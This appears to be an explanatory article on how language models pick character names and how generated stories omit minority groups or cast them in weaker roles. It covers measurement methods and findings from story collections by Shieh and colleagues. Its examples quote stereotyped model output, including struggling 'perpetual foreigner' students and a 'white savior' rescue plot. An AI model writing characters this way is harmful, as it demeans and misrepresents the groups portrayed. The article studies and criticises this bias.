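# Majority Names and Ethnic Stereotypes in Text Written by Language Models

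## Names, stereotypes and representational harm

People use large language models, programs that write text in response to a prompt, to produce stories, classroom exercises, sample biographies and other writing that needs invented people. The prompt often doesn't describe these people, so the model has to choose their names, and a name often points to an ethnic group. Researchers collect many such texts to study which groups' names appear, what roles the characters play and how the text portrays them. Much of this research concerns majority names, whose bearers mostly belong to a country's largest ethnic group, and the stereotypes attached to characters with other names.

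For *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) collected 500,000 texts about life in the United States from language models. One prompt, given to Anthropic's 2023 model Claude 2.0, asked for a story of at most 100 words about "an American star student who mentors a struggling student in foreign language class". In one of the resulting stories, the star student, John, tutors Maria in Spanish. Maria has recently moved from Mexico and has trouble reading and writing Spanish, although it is her native language. OpenAI's ChatGPT 4 received a matching prompt about an engineering class. In its story, Charlie mentors Ahmed, a "cantankerous" student from Cairo who struggles with English as well as with the equations.

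The prompts describe a strong student and a weak student and include the word "American". The models supplied the names and countries of origin and assigned a background to each student.

It helps to ask three separate questions about the text, because a model can do well on one and badly on another. The first is whose names appear. Researchers speak of omission when a group appears less often than it does in a stated comparison population. The second is what roles the characters get. Subordination means that a group appears more often in the weaker role than in the stronger one. The third is how the text describes the characters. A model could name half its characters Maria and still make every Maria the one who needs help, or make Maria the star student and still describe her as having arrived from Mexico last month.

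Newer models add details the prompt didn't specify just as freely. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, sent five bare requests such as "Write a story" to four recent models, 1,000 times each. Of the 20,000 stories, 19,864 had a named character, the same number had a location, and 15,807 gave someone a profession. The name Elias appeared in 26.5% of the stories, Mara in 16.7% and Elara in 13.1%, and just over half of the stories had a lighthouse.

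### How a model picks a name

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, write this step as P = M(x), where the model M turns a prompt x into a probability distribution P over its vocabulary. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step.

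A setting called temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words. At temperature T, each probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/T). Suppose, with invented numbers, that the next word is John with probability 80%, Maria with 15% and Ahmed with 5%. Temperature 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged, temperature 0.5 raises John's to about 96%, and temperature 2 lowers it to about 59%. John remains the most likely name at every temperature because the order never changes. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) reports that raising the temperature did little to make models' stories less alike, though that study compared plots and did not count names.

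A language model predicts each token from the tokens before it. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) describe a name as a single decision that affects an entire story. Once "Maria" appears, the probabilities of "Mexico", "Spanish" and every other word shift.

The probabilities come from training. In pre-training, developers' software repeatedly adjusts a model to better predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. Most of that text comes from the web, and Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that many of the people who produced it do not know they contributed to training. Post-training then shapes the model's replies with example answers and with ratings, often from paid workers who rank one output above another. It tends to narrow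 what a model writes. In the extreme case, called mode collapse, the model repeats a few outputs although many are possible. For example, Hamilton and Mimno found the name Elias about 900 times as often in generated stories as in contemporary published novels.

When the same model is asked for a character's name many times, its answers can vary moderately for one prompt and not at all for another. Voss, in *AI Names*, asked Claude 100 times for the name of a spaceship pilot in a novel and got Kira Voss 31 times, Kira Vance 19 times and other names in the remaining runs. The same experiment for a software developer gave Marcus Chen all 100 times, according to Brzozowski and Chung (2026) in *The Ghost Couple*.

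### What a name signals

Names are an imperfect guide to ethnicity. Shieh and colleagues, using mainly Florida voter records in which people state their own race, estimate that 88.0% of people named John are White and 72.3% of people named Maria are Latine (a gender-neutral form of Latino). More than a quarter of Marias in those records belong to another group, and someone named Joy could belong to any group. What a name suggests about ethnicity also depends on the country, since Maria suggests a minority background in the United States but is a common majority name in Spain.

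Readers and institutions still react to the ethnicity a name suggests, so researchers used names as a stand-in for ethnicity long before chatbots existed. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent employers fictitious résumés and found that applicants with distinctively African American names got fewer callbacks than those with White-sounding names. Latanya Sweeney (2013) found that online searches for names common among Black Americans more often brought up adverts suggesting an arrest record.

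A model's favourite name is not always a majority name. Brzozowski and Chung requested short biographies of invented experts, 30 per model version, at temperature 1. Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, used the name Elena Vasquez in 66% of them. When the prompt called for two people, that name often appeared with Marcus Chen, and some Claude versions added Amara Okafor as a third. American readers would not take Vasquez, Chen or Okafor for majority surnames. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash often used Aris Thorne (up to 93%) and OpenAI's models often used Elara Voss (up to 23%), names that are hard to tie to any particular origin. These habits also change quickly. By Claude Sonnet 4.6, Elena Vasquez appeared in only 6% of biographies. A biography of a lone expert has no struggling student for comparison, so this evidence shows which names appear, but not whether models give them different roles or descriptions.

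### Representational harm

Any harm done by a story whose hero is John would usually be called representational rather than allocative, a distinction that Barocas, Crawford, Shapiro and Wallach drew in a 2017 conference paper and Crawford took up in a keynote lecture the same year. Allocative harm arises when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between groups. Representational harm arises when a system shows some groups in a worse light than others, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) also includes language that "misrepresents the distribution of different social groups in the population", which makes counts of names relevant to representational harm.

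Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, who studied software that labels photographs, stress that the injury is to a group's standing, and so to all its members, whether or not any particular person meets the output. They distinguish four kinds:

- **Stereotyping** spreads overgeneralised beliefs about a group in a way that props up a social hierarchy.
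- **Demeaning** presents members of a group as less worthy of respect.
- **Erasing** fails to acknowledge a group, or the things bound up with its identity.
- **Reifying** treats a group as natural and fixed, when its boundaries are in fact social and keep moving.

Stereotypes can be flattering or even true. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, include flattering ones, such as the myth of the model minority. Katzman and colleagues give the example of labelling software that tends to tag men with their professions and women with their appearance. Each tag may be correct, but together they still imply that work matters for men and looks matter for women.

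Under-representation is harder to classify. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, treats it as erasure because models given an underspecified prompt converge on majority populations, and minorities become statistically invisible. Corvi and colleagues define erasure as something a particular utterance does, such as denying that bisexuality is real, and deliberately exclude approaches that compare distributions. By their definition, a thousand stories without a Native American character might contain no erasing statement. Dhingra's broader usage seems more useful for stories, where the complaint is about absence, but readers comparing studies should check which definition each one uses. Researchers who count names also reify their categories to some extent, since assigning Maria to one and John to another treats those categories as settled.

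Researchers also disagree more fundamentally about where the harm occurs. Corvi and colleagues borrow from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who separated what a speaker does with words (asking for the salt) from what happens as a result (the salt arrives). They treat stereotyping, demeaning and erasing as things a system does, and the further entrenchment of an unjust hierarchy as the resulting harm. They hold that this entrenchment already occurs when the system generates the text. Taken literally, that makes a story harmful even if nobody reads it, which is hard to accept. Chien and Danks (2024), as Corvi and colleagues summarise them, locate the harm in people's psychological states: their sense of identity, their stress, and their feelings about themselves and others. On that view, a count of names is at most evidence of a risk, and establishing harm requires studies of readers.

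Blodgett and colleagues argue that any such study should say which system behaviours are harmful, in what ways, to whom and why, and should treat representational harm as harmful in its own right. They surveyed 146 papers on "bias" in language technology and found that the motivations were often vague. Many papers justified their concern by pointing to unfair decisions that could result, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce allocative harm.

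Even the John and Maria story could harm several different people. In *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022) distinguish the subject of a text from its reader, its apparent author and society at large. Here the subjects are Latino people in general, including those who never use a chatbot. The reader might be a pupil named Maria. A student who hands the story in as her own work becomes its apparent author, so the stereotype is attributed to her.

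### Markedness

John's story never mentions that he is White or where he was born. Linguists call this pattern markedness, in which speakers leave the default identity unstated and name the others. Rauh and colleagues give the example that people say "the gay man" but call a straight man "the man".

*Marked Personas* (2023) tests models by finding the words that distinguish portrayals of a marked group from portrayals of the unmarked default. Part of the test used 30 stories for each of 15 combinations of gender and ethnicity. Apart from explicit identity labels, the only words that distinguished stories about unmarked groups were neutral ones such as "town" and "shop", while those that distinguished stories about Asian characters included "martial arts".

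Which group is treated as the default depends more on social power than on size. *Marked Personas* counts women as marked, although they are not a minority. It is therefore useful to distinguish the dominant group, the one with the most social power, from the largest group, even though the two coincide in many countries. In *We Don't Talk About That*, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund report that models writing in Swedish and in English often treat dominant identities as the default.

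Markedness is also much of the reason names are an appealing measure. Names let a search include characters like John, whose ethnicity the text doesn't label. A search for ethnic labels would miss him and find only Maria and Ahmed, through the mentions of Mexico and Cairo.

### One story and a thousand

Rauh and colleagues distinguish instance harms, which a single output such as a slur can cause by itself, from distributional harms, which appear only across many outputs. For example, the sentence "He was a doctor" is harmless alone, but a model that makes nearly every doctor a man is skewed.

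White people made up 59.3% of the US population in the 2021 census figures that Shieh and colleagues use. If we round this to 60% and assume that every name belongs to exactly one group, a program that drew characters in proportion to the population would produce a White character 60% of the time. A single character with a White-associated name, such as John, would therefore be the most likely result even without any skew. Ten White characters out of ten would occur by chance about six times in a thousand (0.6^10 ≈ 0.006). Over a thousand stories with one character each, the expected count is 600 with a standard deviation of √(1000 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 15.5, and about 95% of such samples would fall between 570 and 630. A count of 800 would be almost 13 standard deviations above the expected count, too far for chance to be a serious explanation.

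The same goes for roles. Some students from Mexico do struggle in Spanish class, and a single story about one of them is not by itself a stereotype.

Developers mostly control models by judging individual replies, which makes it hard to address distributional harms, the ones that appear only across many replies. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), the DeepMind paper on the chatbot Sparrow, acknowledges this problem. A model can obey a rule against stereotypes in every conversation, never writing that women make bad scientists, and still rarely mention a woman when people ask about notable scientists.

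A large sample can mislead when it contains few distinct names, and mode collapse makes this problem worse. If a model answers Marcus Chen a thousand times out of a thousand, the measured share of every ethnic group depends on how the researcher classifies that one name.

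## How to measure whose names a model uses

Researchers run a set of prompts many times, extract the names from the resulting texts and infer ethnic groups from them. They then choose a population for comparison and test whether the groups' shares differ from it by more than chance would produce. Shieh and colleagues did all of this for model-written stories about American life and published enough detail to show how much each choice matters.

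### Prompts, samples and extraction

A useful prompt leaves the character's identity open but fixes the setting, so that there is a population to compare with. Shieh and colleagues wrote prompts for 50 everyday scenarios at school, at work and between partners, friends or siblings. Each scenario has one version with a stronger and a weaker character and one "power-neutral" version without that contrast. They measured omission only on the power-neutral stories, because the other version mixes who appears with who gets which role. The power-neutral prompts for school, though, ask for a student "who excels", and those for work ask for people such as a CEO taking a company public, so in those two settings the count measures whose names models give to successful people.

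Each of the 100 prompts was run 1,000 times on each of five models. Samples this large are needed to measure how often small groups appear. Native Americans are about 1.3% of the US population, so even if a model matched the population exactly, a sample of 50 one-character stories would contain no Native American about half the time (0.987^50 ≈ 0.52). However, more runs of one prompt don't show how a model responds to other prompts, which requires testing a wider range of scenarios.

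There were too many stories (500,000) to read by hand, so the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT 3.5 on 150 hand-labelled stories to extract the names. They compared its output with their own labels on 4,600 stories. 98.1% of the names it extracted were correct, and it found 99.3% of the names present. They also discarded any extracted name that did not appear in the story.

The result was 612,181 named characters with only 2,928 different first names. The prompts ask for about 850,000 characters (30 prompts ask for one character and 70 for two), so roughly 28% have no name. Any group that models tend to leave unnamed is missing from the count.

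### From names to groups

The name likelihood is the share of people with a given name who belong to a given group:

name likelihood = p(name, group) / p(name)

Here p(name, group) is the proportion of people in a reference dataset who have the name and belong to the group, and p(name) is the proportion who have the name. For example, Maria's Latine likelihood is 72.3%.

Good data linking first names to race are hard to find. About 91% of the responses used first names only, and the US census publishes racial data only for surnames. *Demographic aspects of first names* (Tzioumis, 2018) lists 4,250 first names from mortgage applications, but 82% of those applicants are White. *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames* (Rosenman, Olivella and Imai, 2023) covers about 136,000 first names from the voter files of six Southern states, where voters state their own race. Shieh and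 colleagues did not use that list because it merges Native Americans into "Other". They used Florida's voter file alone, with 27.4 million records from 2017 and 2022 and 447,170 different first names. Florida has about 13 million registered voters, so most people must appear in it twice.

With likelihoods in hand, a researcher could assign each name to its likeliest group. Fractional counting instead divides each character among the groups. A group's share is then the average of its likelihoods over all n characters:

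p(group) = (1/n) × (sum of the group's name likelihood for each character)

The difference between the two methods can be large. Take an invented population with only two groups, and a model that writes 100 characters with three names:

| Name (invented figures) | Characters | White likelihood | Black likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claire | 50 | 90% | 10% |
| Jordan | 40 | 60% | 40% |
| Malik | 10 | 20% | 80% |

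Fractional counting gives a White share of 45 + 24 + 2 = 71% and a Black share of 29%. Assigning each name to its most likely group gives 90% and 10%, because every Jordan is counted as White. A stricter rule that keeps only names with at least a 90% likelihood of belonging to one group discards half the characters and counts all the rest as White.

Kozlowski, Murray and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches*, found the same distortion in real data on scientific authors in the United States. Rules with a cut-off undercounted Black authors and overcounted White ones. The researchers also looked up 300 authors by hand, using photographs and CVs, to check how often confident inferences were right. Inferences for Asian and White authors were mostly valid even at likelihoods of 70–79%. Many inferences for Black authors in that band were wrong or uncertain,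 and they became more reliable only from about 90%, so the accuracy of inferences at a given cut-off can differ between groups.

Fractional counting tends to understate how uniform a model's characters are. If a model named every character John, the method would count 88.0% of them as White, because that is John's White likelihood, and assign the other 12% to groups that no reader would notice in the stories. The method assumes that the Johns in stories are as ethnically varied as the Johns in Florida. That may be reasonable for a novelist who draws on acquaintances, but it is doubtful for a model that uses John as its default.

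### The comparison population

The representation ratio compares a group's share of the characters with its share of a chosen population:

representation ratio = p(group among characters) / p(group in the comparison population)

A ratio of 1 means that the shares match, and a ratio below 1 indicates omission. The maximum possible ratio is higher for smaller groups. The White census share is 59.3%, so the White ratio can't exceed 1/0.593 ≈ 1.69, while the ratio of a very small group could in principle reach 50 or more.

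In the power-neutral stories, White shares ranged from 71.0% (ChatGPT 3.5, school) to 84.1% (PaLM 2, a Google model, personal relationships). Shieh and colleagues divided by the census share. The Florida voter file, from which the likelihoods come, is 63.87% White, and dividing by that figure gives noticeably lower ratios:

| Comparison population | White share of 71.0% | White share of 84.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
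| US census (59.3% White) | 1.20 | 1.42 |
| Florida voter file (63.87% White) | 1.11 | 1.32 |

The second comparison matters because names drawn at random from the voter file would not score 1 against the census. A random draw picks each name with probability p(name), and the share of people with that name who are White is p(name, White) / p(name). Multiplying the two gives p(name, White), which sums over all names to the White share of the file, 63.87%. This is 1.08 times the census share, so random draws would seem to over-represent White people by 8%. The measured ratio of 1.20 for ChatGPT 3.5's school stories is 1.08 × 1.11, so White names are still over-represented, but almost half of the apparent excess comes from the mismatch between the two datasets.

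The mismatch is much larger for Asian characters. Rosenman and colleagues put the Asian share of Florida's registered voters at 2.0%, while about 6% of the US population is Asian. A random draw of Florida names would therefore give Asian characters a ratio of about a third against the census. An Asian ratio of 0.4 would be slightly better than that random draw, even though it looks like severe omission.

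One remedy is to reweight the name data. Kozlowski and colleagues multiplied each group's counts by a factor that made its total match the census, then recalculated every name's likelihoods. In Florida's data, 76.4% of people named Mei are Asian. A rough version of this correction, which treats all non-Asian people as one group, would raise that figure to about 91%.

Reweighting only works if each name is as common within a racial group in Florida as it is within that group elsewhere. Using the likelihoods without reweighting instead requires that people with the same name have the same mix of races everywhere. Rosenman and colleagues state both conditions and test them on surnames by comparing their six states with the census. Both hold fairly well, with some exceptions. For example, Nguyen and Patel are more common among Asian voters in those states than among Asian Americans in general,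 because a larger share of the South's Asian population has roots in Vietnam or India. The same test isn't possible for first names because there is no census list of them.

Researchers can also use the workforce of a profession as the baseline instead of the census. In US labour statistics, 36.4% of software developers are Asian. If 10% of a model's fictional developers were Asian, their ratio would be about 1.6 against the census and 0.27 against the profession. Which population a model should match is a question of values, but readers can't interpret a ratio without knowing which one the researcher used.

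### Testing the difference

Shieh and colleagues tested their ratios with the Wilson score interval, a range of plausible values for a proportion that still works when the proportion is close to zero. If a group appears in none of 1,000 stories, the ordinary textbook interval runs from zero to zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never writes about that group. The Wilson interval instead runs from zero to z²/(n + z²), where n is the number of stories and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, so its upper limit here is about 0.38%.

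Such an interval accounts for sampling error but not for errors in the name likelihoods, which can matter a lot when a few names are very common. In Shieh and colleagues' published counts, Sarah and John make up about a quarter of all named characters. If the White likelihoods of these two names were both ten points too low, the White share would be about 2.6 points too low, and generating more stories would not reveal the error.

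Researchers also have to decide whether to count a repeated name every time or only once. *Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026) asked three models who had written particular academic papers, and the models often invented authors. When the researchers counted a surname every time it appeared, the mix of surnames among invented authors closely matched that among real ones. Chinese surnames, for example, made up 17.3% of the invented authors and 16.2% of the real ones. When the researchers counted each distinct surname once, English and other Western surnames were over-represented by a factor of 1.5 to 1.6.

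Both differences were statistically significant, but almost any difference would be in a sample that large. Zhong and colleagues therefore also report Cramér's V, which measures the size of a difference on a scale from 0 to 1 and does not grow with the sample. It was about 0.03 for the first count and 0.10 for the second, both small. Counting every instance is the better way to measure which names readers see, and therefore omission. Counting distinct names shows how many different names a model uses for each group.

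### Where names mislead

A name's racial likelihood describes the people who bear it, but representational harm depends more on whom readers imagine. In the Florida data, a person named Pierre has a 67.9% likelihood of being Black, presumably because many Floridians have Haitian roots, and a person named Akira has a 61.5% likelihood. Readers elsewhere would more likely picture a Frenchman and a Japanese character. Charlie, the star student who tutored Ahmed in the engineering story, has only a 31.3% likelihood of being White, though many readers would probably take him for White.

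Another problem is that a rare name's records may come from very few people. Rosenman and colleagues leave out names with fewer than 25 records, but they combine seven voter files per state, so someone who stayed registered throughout counts seven times. A name with 25 records could therefore belong to only four people. More than 40% of their first names have between 25 and 49 records.

The method fails almost completely for groups without distinctive first names. If Native Americans had exactly the same first names as everyone else, every name would have the same Native American likelihood, and the fractional count would be the same whatever the model wrote. The real situation is close to this. Shieh and colleagues found almost no names in their stories with a Native American likelihood above 10%. A low count could mean that models leave Native Americans out, or that the method can't identify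 them by first name.

Searching for words gives better evidence. Among the 500,000 stories, "Native American" appeared in 109, "Navajo" in 8 and "Cherokee" in 7. Those numbers are very low for a group that makes up over 1% of the population, although the search misses characters whose background isn't stated.

Surnames can be an unreliable guide to ethnicity. Locklear is a traditional surname of the Lumbee, a Native American people in North Carolina. In the census, 77% of Locklears fall into the category that includes Native Americans, but in the voter files that Rosenman and colleagues used, 80% are White and only 4% are in that category. They warn that their lists may be useless for identifying Native American communities.

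People of Middle Eastern or North African descent have no category of their own in the Florida file, and US statistics have traditionally counted them as White. To separate them, Shieh and colleagues used Wikipedia's biographies of living people and treated anyone from a list of countries, ranging from Morocco to Iran, as Middle Eastern or North African. The comparison share also comes from Wikipedia, so the ratio compares the group's share in American stories with its share of notable people worldwide, not its share of the US population. They used a similar method for Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, with a list of places that includes Fiji and East Timor but not Hawaii, but took that group's comparison share from the census.

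Name lists also work poorly outside the country they were made for. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, took candidate names from the six-state list and filtered them with an embedding model, which turns text into numbers that reflect its meaning. Törnberg kept the 200 names that the model linked most distinctively to one of five groups. One group was Arab, a category the list doesn't have. This procedure suits a test of how models react to names, but it selects names by a model's associations rather than people's. Törnberg cautions that the names are specific to the United States. Likelihoods for another country require a large dataset in which people there state their own ethnicity, and many countries don't have one.

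Automatic name classifiers can assign a group to any name, including names on no list. Zhong and colleagues used the classifier ethnicseer to sort surnames into 12 categories, such as English/Western, Chinese, Indian and Middle Eastern. None of the categories is for African or Black American names, so the classifier has to put Okafor in the wrong one. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that surnames are a noisy proxy that mixes up national origin with ethnicity, and they use the classifier only to compare whole distributions.

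### Checking a name list with readers

The most direct way to check a list of names is to ask people what the names suggest to them. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic did this for *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, a study of whether Claude 2.0 would discriminate in decisions such as approving a loan. They needed names that signalled a race without stating it, so they had a language model propose first names and combined these with common surnames, mostly from census data. For Native Americans they used a baby-name website, because the group's most common surnames overlap heavily with those of other groups.

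They then showed raters 198 of the completed decision questions and asked which race or ethnicity most people would associate with the name. The raters' answers matched the intended group this often:

| Intended group | Match |
| --- | --- |
| Asian | 100% |
| White | 100% |
| Hispanic | 86.7% |
| Native American | 75% |
| Black | 57.8% |
| All groups | 83.8% |

The Black names were weaker signals of race than the overall figure suggests, and some, such as Jada Williams and Naomi Green, were ambiguous. Claude 2.0 treated Black and White applicants more alike when names signaled their race than when the prompt stated it, and Tamkin and colleagues concede that the weak names may be part of the reason. The check was also small. If its 198 questions were split about evenly among the groups, each group's score rests on about 40 questions, and chance alone could move the Black score by about 15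 points in either direction.

People don't fully agree on which race or ethnicity a name suggests, even when the name is carefully chosen. *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* reports how people perceived 600 full names. The most recognisable White name was Thomas Wagner, which 93.1% of respondents perceived as White. The highest figures for the other groups were 91% for Wei Li (Asian), 89.1% for Lakisha Jackson (Black), and 87.5% for Julio Perez and Guadalupe Rodriguez (Hispanic). Such ratings are better suited than voter records to studying representational harm, but 600 full names cover only a small part of the names a model might write, and most characters in generated stories have no surname.

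## Names and roles in stories set in the United States

Most of the evidence on who gets which role in model-written stories comes from the collection that contains John and Maria. Between August and November 2023, Shieh and colleagues had five models write 100,000 stories each: ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4 from OpenAI, Claude 2.0 from Anthropic, PaLM 2 from Google and Llama 2 from Meta. The developers have since replaced all five, so the results may not hold for the chatbots people use now.

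Of the 50 scenarios, 15 take place in a school class, 15 involve an occupation and 20 involve partners, friends or siblings. In the neutral version, no character depends on another, as when two partners go on a date. In the unequal version, one character relies on the other, as when a doctor treats a patient in need or someone pays the bill for a partner. The jobs range from cashier to chief executive. A few of the weaker characters are shown in a worse light than just needing help, such as a customer who tried to steal and is caught by the cashier.

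### Who appears

In the neutral stories, White shares ranged from 71.0% to 84.1%. The largest share for any other group was 13.2%, for Latine characters in Claude 2.0's relationship stories. Relative to the census, the median representation ratio for White characters ranged from about 1.25 in school stories to 1.34 in work stories. The medians for minority groups ranged from 0.22 for Middle Eastern and North African characters to 0.66 for Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, both in work stories.

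The 0.22 figure is uncertain because its comparison share comes from Wikipedia biographies. Correcting for the mismatch between Florida's voters and the census lowers the White ratios to about 1.16 and 1.24.

For the school stories, though, comparison with the census understates how overrepresented White students are. Only 45.3% of pupils in US public schools were White in autumn 2021, according to enrolment figures in Shieh and colleagues' supplement. The prompts ask for students who excel, so advanced courses may be a fairer comparison. In the three Advanced Placement subjects among the scenarios (computer science, economics and psychology), White students made up between 48% and 55% of participants. A census ratio of 1.25 corresponds to a White share of about 74%, well above any of these figures.

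The work stories look better when compared with the actual workforce. Across the 14 occupations with data, an average of 74.8% of workers are White, and the models' median was around 79%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because US labour statistics also count many Hispanic workers as White, so the true gap is larger than it looks.

Fewer than 0.5% of characters had non-binary pronouns, except in ChatGPT 3.5's school stories, where 3.9% did. More than 97% of the couples were a man and a woman.

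### Who gets the weaker role

To measure roles, Shieh and colleagues define the subordination ratio:

subordination ratio = p(group | weaker role) / p(group | stronger role)

The ratio is the group's share of all the weaker characters divided by its share of all the stronger ones. Role and group are unrelated at 1, and above 1 the group makes up a larger share of the weaker characters (the struggling students, patients and clients) than of the stronger ones.

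Fifteen unequal school prompts, run 1,000 times on each of five models, produced 75,000 stories, each with one star and one struggling student. Maria was the struggling student in 13,580 stories (18.1%) and the star in 364 (0.49%), so she was struggling about 37 times as often as she was the star. Both percentages are shares of the same 75,000 stories, so the ratio can be calculated directly from the counts. It is about 184 for Juan (2,213 / 12) and about 0.54 for Sarah (5,939 / 10,925).

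The table gives the same calculation for seven common names, with the weaker-role count first.

| Name | School | Work | Relationships |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maria | 13,580 / 364 = 37 | 4,087 / 333 = 12 | 2,439 / 1,561 = 1.6 |
| Juan | 2,213 / 12 = 184 | 186 / 0 | 965 / 115 = 8.4 |
| Jamal | 211 / 40 = 5.3 | 154 / 1 = 154 | 36 / 10 = 3.6 |
| Ahmed | 134 / 0 | 46 / 0 | 36 / 0 |
| Priya | 21 / 52 = 0.40 | 490 / 0 | 10 / 0 |
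| Sarah | 5,939 / 10,925 = 0.54 | 5,193 / 6,822 = 0.76 | 7,563 / 12,072 = 0.63 |
| John | 3,005 / 5,239 = 0.57 | 2,872 / 9,659 = 0.30 | 4,013 / 17,565 = 0.23 |

Dividing raw counts works only if models name both characters equally often. If many patients and customers have no name, the work ratios here are too low for every name, including John.

Maria accounts for nearly one in five struggling students, more than Sarah and John combined. In the 75,000 neutral school stories, where every student excels, the name appears only 550 times. So the models mostly used the name when the prompt called for someone who needed help.

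Priya and Amari are exceptions in stories about school. In the Florida data, 86.4% of people named Amari identify as Black. Amari was the star student 1,251 times and the struggling one twice. All the stories with Amari or Priya as the star came from PaLM 2, which used Amari for about 8% of its star students. Priya is not an exception in stories about work, where she was the new employee or another weaker character 490 times and never the stronger one.

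One model's frequent use of one name can therefore reverse or inflate a result for a whole group. In a short 2025 summary of the study, Shieh and colleagues report that Claude cast Juan as the struggling student 1,380 times, which is 62% of all the struggling Juans, and as the star once. The other four models together have 833 struggling Juans and 11 stars. Their ratio of about 76 is still very lopsided, but it's less than half the ratio of 184 for all five models.

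### From names to groups

Ethnic groups are harder to measure than individual names, because fractional counting assigns part of every common name to every group. If 2% of Sarahs were Asian (an invented figure), the 10,925 Sarahs who appear as star students would add about 218 Asian stars. Priya appears as a star 52 times and has a 68.2% likelihood of being Asian, so that name would add only 35, and the "Asian" ratio would mostly reflect how the stories use the name Sarah.

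This probably explains some odd results in a later version of the study, *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases in Narratives*, by Shieh, Vassel and colleagues. Its overall ratios count every name. For Asian women, the median across models was 0.45 at school, 3.75 at work and 2.18 in relationships. For Asian men, it was 7.70 at school, 0.86 at work (not significantly different from 1) and 1.46 in relationships. At school, the ratio was 0.25 for White women and 0.69 for White men.

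To reduce the influence of names like Sarah, the researchers also calculate a median over thresholds. They keep only names whose likelihood of belonging to the group exceeds 1%, compute the ratio, then do the same for 2%, 3% and so on up to 100%, and take the median of the results. They do this separately for men and women. This avoids having to defend any one cut-off, but it weights thresholds equally and not characters. Here is an invented model that gives Latina characters only three names:

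| Name (invented figures) | Latine likelihood | Weaker role | Stronger role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diana | 40% | 300 | 200 |
| Lucia | 72% | 900 | 30 |
| Guadalupe | 90% | 20 | 1 |

For simplicity, this calculation uses plain counts. At thresholds from 1 to 39, all three names pass and the ratio is 1,220 / 231 ≈ 5.3. From 40 to 71, only Lucia and Guadalupe pass and the ratio is 920 / 31 ≈ 30. From 72 to 89, only Guadalupe passes and the ratio is 20. The median of these 89 values is 20, so the group's result comes from Guadalupe alone, the name of 21 of the 1,451 characters.

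The ratios in the hundreds and thousands come from this measure. The largest is 1,308.6, for Latino male students in Claude 2.0's school stories. The ratio for Asian women was 352.2 in Claude 2.0's work stories and 172.6 in ChatGPT 4's school stories, even though their overall ratio in school stories across models was below 1.

I would not put much weight on the size of these numbers.

The ratio for Juan in Claude's stories is very uncertain because its denominator is a single star student. If such stars are rare random events, an observed count of one fits a true expected count anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6, so the ratio could be as low as 250 or as high as 55,000. When the denominator is zero, the ratio is undefined, so for individual names the researchers use Laplace smoothing, which adds a small constant to each count. Adding 1 to Ahmed's school counts gives 135 / 1 = 135, while adding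 0.5 to the same counts gives 134.5 / 0.5 = 269.

The direction of the results is much more reliable. The threshold median can be calculated for 120 combinations of model, setting, gender and minority group, and in 104 of them (87%) the group leaned towards the weaker role. White characters leaned that way in 1 of 30 combinations. The 120 results aren't independent, because the same few names recur in many of them, but smoothing can't produce a pattern that consistent.

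### The classroom stories again

*The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms* (Vassel, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) uses a plain percentage, which avoids the huge values that ratios can produce when the denominator is small. It reanalyses the 150,000 school stories from the same collection, so it adds detail but no independent confirmation. Maria was a struggling student in about 93% of her appearances, compared with less than 25% for Sarah. A name spread evenly over all the roles would be struggling about a third of the time, because neutral stories have one excelling student and unequal stories have one excelling and one struggling student.

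Vassel and colleagues also divided the subjects into two groups, one for science and technology and one for humanities and social sciences. Only 30% of Maria's stories fell in the science group, which they read as a sign that models keep Latina students out of science. But if that group consists of maths, science, engineering, computer science and economics, it has 5 of the 15 subjects, and an even spread would put 33% of Maria's stories there. Sarah's stories split almost equally between the two groups, so the names do differ, but Maria's 30% is close to what the prompts alone would produce.

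Native American students hardly appear. Of the 47 school stories that mention Native Americans, more than three quarters treat them as a topic in history or social studies. When a Native American student does succeed, the story tends to present it as astonishing. In the first sentence of one ChatGPT 4 story, Ben, who is brilliant at economics, "defied stereotypes." Vassel and colleagues chose to quote the most egregious stories, so the quotations don't indicate how common such stories are.

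### Foreigners and rescuers

Shieh and colleagues read samples of stories with the most common minority names and coded the patterns that recurred. The most common pattern for Latine, Asian and Middle Eastern characters was the "perpetual foreigner", the stereotype that members of a group are outsiders however long they or their families have lived in the country. Maria from Mexico and Ahmed from Cairo both fit it, and in some other ChatGPT 4 stories Ahmed comes from a "war-torn nation". In a PaLM 2 story, John, "an American software developer", mentors Priya, his new Indian employee, and helps her adjust to American work culture. Priya learns quickly, and nothing in the story insults her, but she is foreign, junior and grateful. She is never the mentor in any of the work stories.

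The other recurring plot is a rescue, which the researchers call the "white savior" stereotype. In a Claude 2.0 story, Jamal, a father of three, has lost his job and can't feed his family. Sara, a social worker, arranges groceries, free summer meals and a payment plan with the power company. Jamal is amazed, and Sara replies that helping people is her calling. Jamal does nothing for himself in the story and serves mainly to show how good Sara is.

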